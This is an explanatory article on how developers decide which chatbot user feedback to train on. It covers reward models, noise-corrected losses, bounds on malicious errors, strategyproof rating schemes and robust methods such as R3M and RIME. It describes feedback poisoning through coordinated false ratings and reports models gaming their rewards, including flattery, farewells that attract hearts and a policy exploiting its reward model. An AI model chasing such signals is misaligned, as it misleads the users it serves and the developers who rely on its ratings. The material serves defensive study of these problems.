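# How a learning system decides which user feedback to learn from

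## What user feedback is and where it can be stopped

Chatbots and other products built on large language models collect reactions from their users. A user might click a thumbs-up, correct a wrong date, rephrase a question, or give up on a task halfway. A feedback signal is any such reaction that a developer treats as a judgement of the model's output, and some companies train later versions of their models on these signals. Users bring requests and standards that paid raters may not share, but they also misclick, misread and disagree with one another, and a few want the model to misbehave. A developer who trains on their reactions therefore needs a gate, which is any rule that decides whether, and how strongly, a signal may change the model. A gate can filter signals, keeping or discarding each one outright, or weight them so that some count more than others.

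Explicit feedback is what users give on purpose through a control such as a thumbs-up button. It can be very sparse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found heart reactions on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant. Natural feedback is the judgement contained in what users say or do next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted it into five types: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user turns contained feedback, but very little of it was praise. Natural feedback is plentiful but has to be detected, and the language model that Liu, Zhang and Choi prompted to detect it missed about two thirds of it in those conversations.

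### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a user asks an assistant to scale a bread recipe from four people to twelve. The assistant gives the wrong amount of flour, and she clicks the thumbs-down button.

The product logs the click together with its context. In the dataset of Han and his co-authors, each record holds up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response and the reaction. Some products also ask for a reason. After a thumbs-down on BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta launched in 2022, users could choose "nonsensical", "off topic", "inappropriate" or "other". Even with a reason attached, the record does not contain the correct answer, such as the right quantity of flour for a recipe.

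Large products log far more data than they can train on, so they discard most of it early. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built fifteen successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's pipeline removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, prunes near-duplicate prompts, and caps the share of any one character at 3%. Filters like these could remove the flour complaint for reasons unrelated to whether it was right.

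If the feedback survives, the developer turns it into a label. The simplest scheme is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Han and his co-authors gave a 1 to every response with a heart and a 0 to every response without one, so most of their zeros mean that the user gave no feedback, not that the user disliked the response. Many training methods instead need a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label for the preferred one. A thumbs-down on its own covers only one response, but the developer can generate a second and pay annotators to compare the two, as Meta does with conversations from its character product. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative shown. For example, if the bread needs 1,500 grams, an answer of 1,400 can be preferred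 to an answer of 500, even though both are wrong.

The next step is usually a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score responses that nobody has rated. The standard recipe for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for the chosen response gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability.

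The formula also determines how much each pair changes the scores. The change is proportional to one minus the probability that the reward model already gave to the recorded choice, so a wrong label has the most effect where the reward model was right. For example, if the model ranks a pair correctly with a lead of 2, a correct label gives a factor of 0.12. Reversing the label raises the factor to 0.88, more than seven times as much.

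Ratings of single responses can also train a reward model, as an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will get a thumbs-up or a heart. Other methods don't need a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, but it needs pairs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most user feedback doesn't come in pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) accepts a single rated response. It compares the model's probability of producing that response with the probability under a fixed reference model, then raises the model's probability after a thumbs-up or lowers it after a thumbs-down. *KTO* (2024) tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it still outperformed DPO after up to 90% of the approved examples were removed. KTO suits the flour complaint, but the update only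 makes the wrong quantity less likely and has no information about what should replace it.

Once developers have a reward model, they update the policy, the model that produces the responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this reinforcement learning step. The policy generates responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Developers usually combine several signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the signals' relative weights affect the result. Developers then evaluate the new model with fixed test sets, hands-on sessions by experts, and safety checks. The last test before release is commonly an A/B test, in which some randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the old one. Meta's character team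 typically gives each group 10% of traffic and compares them over a week.

### Where a gate can act

A gate on the single signal acts first and uses the least information, often one click and one conversation. A gate on the user can use everything that person has rated. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a model on part of the BlenderBot 3 feedback, compared its predictions with the ratings held back, and dropped the ratings of users who disagreed with it too often. This rule treats all such users as careless or hostile, including any whose judgement is unusual but sound.

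Later in the process, the developer can keep every rating but give less weight to the resulting reward. Han et al. held the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight of a reward model trained on heart reactions. At a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% in a live test while the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28%, helpfulness fell by 16%, and the model began to end conversations for no reason. Nie et al. are stricter with thumbs ratings. They keep reward models trained on user reactions out of reinforcement learning and use them only to help rank candidate answers, the best of which may become a training example. Both methods treat honest and dishonest ratings alike because the reward model has already combined them.

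Developers can also limit how far training moves the model. Reinforcement learning commonly includes a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, and some algorithms also cap how much a single step can gain from changing the probability of a response. Meta's twelfth character model shows why a limit matters. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, against 50 to 65% for successful versions. In the live test, however, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had begun producing answers for which the reward model's scores meant little, and they now try to keep the reward model's preference rate below 65%. This threshold is a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases and one clear failure,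 but it limits the damage from bad feedback that nobody has identified.

The release is the last point where feedback can be stopped. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average score from their heart-reaction model on a fixed set of prompts and the actual change in hearts once users had the new version. They propose using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would make things worse. But the score predicts hearts, so a release gate built on it misses the same problems as training on hearts. A/B tests can miss problems too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o that flattered its users, although the users in the test had seemed to like it. A release gate can catch consequences that no earlier gate can, but it has to accept or reject the combined effect of thousands of ratings in one decision.

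### Five reasons to reject a signal

The complaint about the flour may be wrong, perhaps because the user misread a correct quantity. Checking it requires a source of truth outside the rating: a calculation, a second rater, or a trusted set, which is a small body of feedback independently checked for correctness. Formal noise models reduce this kind of error to a flip rate, the probability that a label is the opposite of the truth.

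Many user complaints about BlenderBot 3 were doubtful. Xu et al. asked crowdworkers to judge the chatbot's messages, with three crowdworkers per message. The crowdworkers rated as good 53.2% of the messages that users had marked "nonsensical", compared with 82.5% of unmarked messages and 89.7% of liked ones. A complaint was therefore still informative, and more so than a like. The crowdworkers could also be wrong, because they had not asked the question and a user sometimes knows better than a stranger whether it was answered.

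A signal can also be correct but useless. If the current model already gets the recipe right, or if hundreds of people have reported the same mistake, one more complaint will barely change the model. To detect this, the system has to check the signal against the model being trained, because checking only whether the signal is correct will find no error. For example, when Nie and his co-authors choose prompts for reinforcement learning, they generate several responses to each prompt and favour the prompts whose responses differ most in reward score.

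These two tests can conflict. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the labels that change the reward model most are the ones it rated improbable. Some of these labels show what the model has yet to learn, and others are people's mistakes. A rule that favors improbable labels to speed up learning will therefore collect mistakes, and a rule that drops them to remove mistakes will also lose useful labels. Measuring more precisely how improbable each label is does not help with either problem.

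A user may also give a thumbs-down because the answer used grams and she wanted cups. Her rating is sincere and correct for her, but it would be a bad lesson to apply to everyone. Fact-checking the answer won't reveal this, so the developer needs to know how other people rate similar answers or how she has rated other answers. The rating is still useful for her own settings, so discarding it would be a waste.

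Some signals reward something other than quality. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in Han et al.'s data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The policy they trained hardest on hearts used the word in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%. Nie et al. saw a related distortion in thumbs-ups. Users tend to pass over a clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that comes later, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over useful questions. None of these clicks is false, so people can detect the problem only by comparing many liked and unliked responses and finding that they differ in farewells, length or emoji.

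Removing individual examples may do little to correct this bias. Users seldom reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. When Han and his co-authors filtered out examples that taught the reward model to penalise refusals, the bias barely changed, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward.

Finally, the complaint may be an attack. Someone clicks thumbs-down on the correct quantity, perhaps from several accounts, so that the model will learn a wrong one. Poisoning means giving feedback to plant a behaviour in the trained model. Unlike a user who makes an honest mistake, an attacker chooses which ratings to falsify, can rate truthfully everywhere else, and can adjust once a detector starts to catch the false ratings. Useful tests check for coordination across accounts, times and topics.

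Offensive language in a conversation is weaker evidence of misleading feedback than one might expect. Xu and colleagues classed a BlenderBot 3 conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which covered about a quarter of conversations. Likes were less reliable in these conversations than elsewhere, but crowdworkers still rated 80.9% of the liked messages as good, compared with 76.6% of the unmarked ones. Users can also give misleading feedback without trying to influence training. Liu and colleagues found people praising a model for going along with a harmful request, to coax it further. A pipeline that treats this praise as a sign of quality will reinforce the compliance.

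### What a detector's mistakes cost

How much a gate helps depends on the base rate, the share of signals that are bad. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 ratings are malicious. A detector flags 95% of the malicious ratings and 5% of the rest, and the developer discards every flagged rating.

| | Discarded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
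| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Discarding the flagged ratings reduces the malicious share of those kept from 1% to about 0.05%. But only 16% of the discarded ratings are malicious, so a rating this detector flags is probably fine. If 1,000 of the 10,000 ratings had been malicious, the same detector would have discarded 950 malicious ratings and 450 good ones, and about two-thirds of the flagged ratings would have been malicious. A developer who knows only the detector's two error rates cannot tell which situation applies.

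Losing 495 good ratings out of 9,900 does little harm if they are a random sample. An anomaly detector will instead flag people who write in an unusual dialect, experts who disagree with the majority, and the first few users to hit a new fault, whose reports may not be duplicated in the remaining ratings. Using an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person, carries a similar risk. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised answers written with and without access to a user's feedback. When a fix was possible only with the feedback, the judges frequently preferred the answer without the fix. A gate that relied on such a judge would tend to reject feedback for containing information the judge lacked.

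The developer can give the flagged ratings a lower weight or have a person review them, instead of keeping them at full weight or discarding them. At a minute each, the 590 flagged ratings take about ten hours to review and all 10,000 take about 167, though the review is only worth the time if the reviewer can recognise an attack.

The harm from the five malicious ratings that get through is harder to estimate because it depends on which subjects they concern. An attacker has no reason to scatter them. If all five concern one obscure product that only three honest users have rated, they outnumber the honest ratings of that product, and the reward model will learn from them accordingly. They would have little effect if they were scattered among the 9,410 ratings on every kind of subject.

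## What theory says can be separated

Researchers have studied learning from faulty labels since the 1980s, and what they can prove depends on what causes the faults. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes benign noise, a random process that affects every example in the same way, from adversarial noise, where an opponent can choose what to corrupt. A developer can cancel benign noise on average without identifying which ratings are wrong. Adversarial noise is much harder to handle, and once false ratings may be in the majority, no method can reliably recover the truth without outside information.

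### Random flips

In the simplest model, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988, every label has the same probability $e$ of being flipped, whatever the example is about. The developer knows $e$ but not which labels are wrong.

Training minimises a loss, such as the negative logarithm in the Bradley-Terry recipe. Write $L_{\text{given}}$ for the loss with the recorded label and $L_{\text{opp}}$ for the loss with that label reversed. The developer wants a mixture $aL_{\text{given}} + bL_{\text{opp}}$ that equals, on average over the random flips, the loss on the true label. The recorded label is true with probability $1-e$. The true label's loss must end up with a total weight of 1 and the false label's loss with a total weight of 0, so

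$$(1-e)a + eb = 1, \qquad ea + (1-e)b = 0.$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the corrected loss:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{given}} - e\,L_{\text{opp}}}{1-2e}$$

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derived this correction for classifiers. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied it to direct preference optimisation and noted that it also works for reward models. At a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label gets −0.33. At 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2. At 0.5, the labels are random and the denominator is zero, so the weights are undefined.

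The table below shows the effect of the negative weight when 20% of labels are flipped. It uses the earlier example of a pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a lead of 2, where a clean label pushes with a strength of 0.12. It also includes the conservative loss, a common alternative that adds the two losses with weights $1-e$ and $e$. Each push is towards the recorded label, so a flipped label pushes the wrong way.

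| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Average push towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Corrected | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |

With the uncorrected loss, flipped labels reduce the better response's lead until the model gives it an 80% chance of winning, which is how often the recorded label favours it. The model still ranks the better response first, but with less confidence. The corrected loss restores the average push of a clean label by giving every label more weight. Each flipped label therefore does more damage than before, and the correct labels have to outweigh it.

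This makes training noisier. Ray Chowdhury and his co-authors give an error bound that is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs. With a flip rate of 0.2, 10,000 pairs give about the same accuracy as 3,600 clean ones, and with a flip rate of 0.4, about the same as 400.

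Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. A separate sentiment model decided which of two reviews was better, and the researchers then reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while the uncorrected loss reached 0.88 and the conservative loss 0.83. When they trained a reward model first, the corrected loss again scored highest, at 0.94, but the conservative loss (0.87) did better than the uncorrected one (0.78). The researchers flipped the labels by the same process that the formula describes, so the experiment shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold.

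Users' mistakes often run more in one direction than the other, and the version by Natarajan and colleagues allows for this with two flip rates. In an invented example, users give a thumbs-down to 10% of good answers and a thumbs-up to 60% of bad ones. A classifier that learns to predict the more common rating would approve everything, because even bad answers get more thumbs-ups than thumbs-downs. With flip rates $\rho_g = 0.1$ for good answers and $\rho_b = 0.6$ for bad ones, the corrected losses are

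$$\text{thumbs-up: } \frac{(1-\rho_b)L_{\text{up}} - \rho_g L_{\text{down}}}{1-\rho_g-\rho_b}, \qquad \text{thumbs-down: } \frac{(1-\rho_g)L_{\text{down}} - \rho_b L_{\text{up}}}{1-\rho_g-\rho_b}.$$

A thumbs-up then has weights of 1.33 and −0.33, and a thumbs-down has weights of 3 and −2. The thumbs-down counts for more because users this lenient rarely complain without cause. The method works as long as the two rates add to less than 1.

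Real users violate the assumption that the flip rate is unrelated to the subject. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong, but 60% of the labels on one question are wrong because most people share a misconception about it. Correcting for a 10% flip rate leaves the false answer in the majority on that question and makes the model more confident in it.

The developer also has to estimate the rate. If 80% of users choose one answer, it could be that everyone would prefer it on reflection and 20% misclicked, or that nobody misclicked and 20% disagree. The labels are the same in both cases. Both papers suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out labels. But if the same users supplied the held-out labels, those labels contain the same misconceptions. If the developer guesses too high, for example by assuming 0.4 when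 the true rate is 0.2, the corrected loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so training keeps increasing the lead.

### Errors that someone chooses

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replaced chance with an opponent. Each example is honest with probability $1-\beta$. Otherwise the opponent supplies anything at all, knowing the correct rule and the current state of the learning algorithm, and with unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that a learner who wants an error rate below $\varepsilon$ can succeed in general only if

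$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The proof makes two situations look identical. In a simplified version, a developer has 1,000 honest ratings, 100 of which concern scaling recipes, and an attacker adds 100 false ratings, all about scaling recipes. The developer sees 100 ratings in favour of one method of scaling and 100 against it. If the other method had been correct, the attacker could have produced the same ratings by taking the opposite side. The developer has to guess, and a wrong guess means failing on 10% of honest requests. The attacker needed only 100 of the 1,100 ratings, or 9.1%, which is $0.1/1.1$.

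Collecting more data under the same conditions doesn't help, since the number of false ratings grows along with the number of honest ones. Below the limit, learning may be possible, but the number of examples needed rises steeply as the malicious rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that this number includes a term of order $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the malicious rate and the limit. For a target error of 10%, that term is about 1,000 when the malicious rate is one percentage point below the limit, and about 100,000 when it is 0.1 points below.

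Kearns and Li showed that when a developer chooses from a finite set of rules, picking the one that disagrees with the fewest examples succeeds if the sample is large enough and the malicious rate is below $\varepsilon/4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. For a target error of 10%, this means less than 2.5% of the ratings can be malicious. The developer doesn't have to identify the attackers, but searching through all the rules may take impossibly long.

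A developer who trains only on approvals can also tolerate far fewer honest mistakes. Kearns and Li found that a learner that uses only positive or only negative examples, and knows only an upper bound on the error rate, faces the limit of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ even when misclassification is random. With both kinds of example, a learner can tolerate random error rates close to one half for many kinds of rule. Without examples of bad answers, a learner can't distinguish a bad answer that users approve by mistake from an unusual good one.

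The positive result assumes that honest users are always right, but honest users sometimes make mistakes. It also measures error across all requests, whereas an attacker may care about only a few. If one request in 10,000 mentions a certain product, a model can give the attacker's answer to all of those requests and still be 99.99% accurate. The developer would have to keep malicious ratings below about 0.01% to rule that out by limiting the overall error.

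### An attacker with a known budget

The developer can do better if something stops the attacker from concentrating false ratings. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, a draft by Yang, Lyu and colleagues from the University of California, Davis, analyses a system that learns while people are still giving feedback. The system compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference behaviour $m$ times and estimates a reward from the average result. The attacker can reverse up to $C$ of those $m$ comparisons, and the developer knows $C$ but not the attacker's plan.

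Reversing $C$ comparisons can change the average by at most $C/m$, so the developer chooses an $m$ large enough to make that shift harmless. The system also raises low averages slightly, so that it keeps trying behaviours that the attacker may have marked down. Under these conditions, Yang and his co-authors proved that the system learns a nearly optimal policy with high probability, whichever comparisons the attacker reverses, up to $C$ of them. They note that no algorithm can defend against an attacker who can reverse any number of comparisons.

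Their test used an 11-by-11 grid in which moving right was the best action and the attacker wanted the system to move down. The attack succeeded when there was no defence, but with the defence the system chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as when nobody attacked. But the settings they list imply about eight trillion comparisons for each behaviour, and the attacker could reverse about 5 million of them, or one in every 1.6 million.

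Chatbot users don't provide this kind of repetition. A user normally rates an answer that nobody else has seen, so one false rating can be the only rating that answer gets. A developer could group similar answers to get more ratings for each group, but the attacker's share of each group's ratings would depend on how many accounts the attacker controls, which the developer doesn't know.

### When most of the ratings may be false

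*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what a learner can recover when only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is real and the rest could be anything. If $\alpha$ is one half or less, the learner may have no way to tell which data is real.

Suppose 500 accounts consistently say that a recipe needs 1,500 grams of flour and another 500 say it needs 500 grams. Either the first group is honest and the second is lying, or the reverse. The developer has the same 1,000 ratings in both cases, so any fixed rule for processing them gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. A rule that chooses at random will be right no more than half the time in at least one of the cases. A more powerful detector would do no better, because it would have the same ratings to work from.

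This can happen on a single subject even when attackers are rare overall. For the obscure product with three honest ratings and five malicious ones, $\alpha$ is 3/8.

The developer can still narrow down the possibilities. Charikar et al. showed that in many problems an algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The list's length depends on $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data that is real, and not on the number of ratings. If half of the data is real, the list might have two entries. This works because false data either resembles the real data and does little harm, or differs from it and forms a separate cluster. An attacker can therefore create convincing false clusters but can't easily hide the real one.

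After learning the candidates from the large untrusted dataset, the system needs a trusted set only to rule out the wrong ones. Charikar and colleagues expect that about $\log m$ verified examples are enough to choose among $m$ candidates. Suppose each wrong candidate has a 50% chance of agreeing with any one verified example. A given wrong candidate then has about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing with all of the first ten. With ten candidates, the chance that any wrong one survives those ten examples is below 1%. With 100 candidates, 14 examples are enough to keep that chance below 1%.

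The verified examples must cover the points on which the candidate models differ. If two candidates disagree only about a product that appears in 1% of requests, a random set of 100 verified examples has a 37% chance of containing no requests about that product. A developer who already has the candidates can avoid this by looking for requests on which they disagree and verifying those.

Choosing the best candidate also doesn't make it more accurate. When $\alpha$ is below one half, the error that Charikar and his co-authors could guarantee in estimating an average grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could only produce low-accuracy lists, so the answer chosen with the trusted set was inaccurate too. It treats the best accuracy achievable with a few trusted examples as a recently posed open problem.

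Users break the assumption that all the honest data comes from one source with one truth. People who want recipes in grams and people who want cups would form two clusters, both of them honest. A trusted set would still select one cluster, but the selection would reflect whom the developer asked to build the set, not who was lying.

### Users who exaggerate

Users who are neither careless nor hostile may still exaggerate their ratings to influence the model. For example, someone who thinks an answer deserves 7 out of 10 may give it a 10 to pull the average up. If nine other people gave it an average of 5, an honest 7 makes the overall average 5.2 and a dishonest 10 makes it 5.5. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes a weighting scheme to remove this incentive.

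In each round, every rater reports a probability that the first of two responses is better. The system combines the reports using a weight for each rater, trains on the result and releases the model. It then learns from customers' experience which response was actually better, recorded as 1 or 0, and updates each rater's weight:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times \big(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error of the reports}\big)$$

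In this formula $\alpha$ is a step size, not the fraction of real data. Squared error encourages honesty because of a simple property. If a rater believes the probability is $q$ but reports $x$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $x = q$. A rater who believes 0.7 and reports it has an expected error of 0.21. Reporting 1 instead raises the expected error to 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets the step size at about 0.12. If this situation came up every round, the honest rater would finish with about three times the expected weight of the exaggerator.

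Hao and Duan also proved that the system's total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. With equal weights, the average gap doesn't disappear. They confirmed this in simulations with randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

The scheme depends on finding out later which response was better, but for most ratings of a chatbot that never happens. It also assumes raters want weight for its own sake, but an attacker could rate honestly for months to build up weight and then use it on the one subject that matters to them. The scheme treats a preference as a forecast of what customers will prefer, so a person with unusual tastes who reports them honestly loses influence.

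*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that raters care about how the final model behaves. In its two-person example, one person can be read as valuing only brevity and the other only detail. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, and answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both people are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so a system that maximises total value chooses A. If the first person pretends to dislike detail as strongly as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, and the system chooses B. The lie raises the first person's benefit from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second person's from 1/2 to 0.

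A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying in this way. Kleine Buening and his co-authors proved that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about voting. The theorem shows that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter and ignore everyone else, or always choose between the same two options, which may leave out every option that people like.

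The method avoids this result by adding the assumption that the policy can adjust each quality of an answer independently. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each quality. Medians are resistant to exaggeration. For example, if five people want levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the person who wants 7 claims to want 100. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then picks the policy with the best worst-case result. Honesty is only approximately the best strategy for raters, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each person rates more pairs.

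Hao and Duan concluded that the median fails to produce honest ratings. In their model, each rater wants the system to select their own report, so everyone converges on the same arbitrary number, whatever they believe. Whether a median produces honest ratings therefore depends on what raters want, which a developer can't infer from the ratings.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' extra assumption doesn't fit written answers well, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The method also needs many ratings from each person. One term in its error bound grows with the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings per person, so if the number of raters doubles, each must rate four times as many pairs to keep that term the same. If a product gets hearts on 0.1% of its messages, most of its users will never rate enough answers for the method to estimate their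 preferences.

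## Experiments that remove or repair doubtful labels

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can still use a reward model to check how plausible each label is, then drop the implausible ones, reverse them or reduce their effect. Researchers have tested many gates of this kind since 2024, usually with the same design. They take a set of preference pairs and either reverse some of the labels or rely on the mistakes already there. They then train one model on all the data and another on the gated data, and compare the two.

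Some experiments reverse labels, so researchers know exactly which ones are wrong, but they have to guess what mistakes people make. These experiments often use simulated robots, because the simulator can calculate how good any movement really was. Other experiments use the mistakes already in a dataset, often Anthropic-HH, a public collection of more than 170,000 conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Those mistakes are realistic, but nobody knows where they are, so researchers can only measure whether the trained model got better.

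### Limiting the effect of an implausible label

R3M, a method from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives every pair its own error term, $\delta_i$. The error term is added to the chosen response's lead in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a large $\delta_i$ means that something other than quality explains the choice. Training adjusts the scores and the error terms together to minimise

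$$\sum_i \Big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i}) + \delta_i\big) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big].$$

Without the penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$, the method could explain away every label. With it, an error term stays at zero unless the label is implausible enough to justify the cost. For any given scores, the best value is

$$\delta_i = \max\big(0,\ \log(1/\lambda - 1) - \text{lead}_i\big).$$

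Substituting the best $\delta_i$ into the formula caps the push from any label at $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, a label that contradicts a lead of 2 pushes with 0.3 instead of 0.88, while a label that agrees with the lead still pushes with 0.12. If one in five labels on such pairs is wrong, the average push towards the truth is 0.04, compared with −0.08 in ordinary training.

Bukharin and colleagues also proved that R3M learns the true scores about as fast as training on clean labels would, as long as there are no more wrong labels than scores to learn. With many more wrong labels, learning can be slower. But their theorem sets $\lambda$ to 1 in the notation above, where an error term always adds more penalty than it takes off the loss. All the error terms therefore stay at zero, and R3M becomes ordinary training. So the theorem shows that a small enough number of wrong labels does little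 harm, with or without the gate.

The evidence that the gate itself helps comes from experiments on three simulated robots. The researchers generated labels with three kinds of mistake and expressed each result as a fraction of what a robot achieves when it trains on the true score. When mistakes fell mostly on close comparisons, R3M raised a hopping robot's result from 0.36 to 0.65 at the highest noise level. Gains were mostly smaller when the simulated rater gave too much weight to the end of each movement. The harshest test reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons, about a quarter of all labels by the researchers' formula. The hopper then reached 0.16 with R3M and 0.08 without it, and the other two robots did little better. A gate that relies on the reward model can't do much once confident mistakes on easy cases have made that model inaccurate.

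For language, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on Anthropic-HH and on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, without adding any label errors. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the trained models' answers with the model's answers from before preference training, on 800 prompts per task. R3M won 64.1% of the dialogue comparisons, against 59.9% for ordinary DPO, and 62.1% of the summary comparisons, against 57.7%. The gains are modest, since each rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 percentage points. R3M also stayed ahead of DPO when the researchers reversed a further 10% or 20% of the labels at random.

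### Dropping labels during training

RIME drops implausible labels altogether. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, started from a simple argument. Suppose the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%. It must then give every reversed label at most 10%, and a threshold at 10% separates the two perfectly. RIME keeps a label if

$$-\ln P(\text{label}) < -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t s,$$

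where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the pairs it kept in the previous update, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $s$ is the standard deviation of the left-hand side, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the gate more tolerant early on, when the robot is still trying new movements and the reward model is often wrong about them. For example, if every label kept last time had a probability of at least 90% and $s$ is 0.5, RIME keeps labels above about 2% at first and above about 6% later. It reverses any label with a probability below 0.1%.

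Early mistakes compound because the model trained on the kept labels is also used to choose which labels to keep next. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave RIME a warm start. Before anyone compares movements, the robot explores on its own and receives an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar positions. The reward model learns to predict this reward, so it already contains some information when the first labels arrive.

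The researchers tested RIME on six simulated tasks and randomly reversed labels at five rates, up to 30%. The table gives average results for two of the tasks, a walking task measured by a numerical score and a button-pressing task measured by success rate.

| Method | Walking, 10% flipped | Walking, 30% flipped | Button, 10% flipped | Button, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, no warm start | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
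| Gate only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On the walking task with 10% flipped labels, the gate did worse than no gate until the researchers added the warm start. Results varied widely between the five runs, but they support the concern about early mistakes. The walking task supplied far fewer labels than the button task, so the reward model had less chance to recover from them.

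RIME builds on PEBBLE, the standard method. Averaged over all five flip rates, RIME beat PEBBLE on five of the six tasks and roughly tied on the other. Three newer methods, designed to learn from fewer labels, mostly did worse than PEBBLE. RIME still needed more comparisons as the flip rate rose. At a 30% flip rate, doubling the number of comparisons raised its success on the button task from 39% to 80%.

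A cruder gate, which drops the pairs with the highest loss up to a fixed share of the data, also did well, reaching 74% on the button task at a 30% flip rate. However, its limit happened to equal the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know. Label smoothing, which treats each label as probably rather than certainly right, reached only 28%, but the researchers had set it to treat every label as 95% certain when only 70% were correct.

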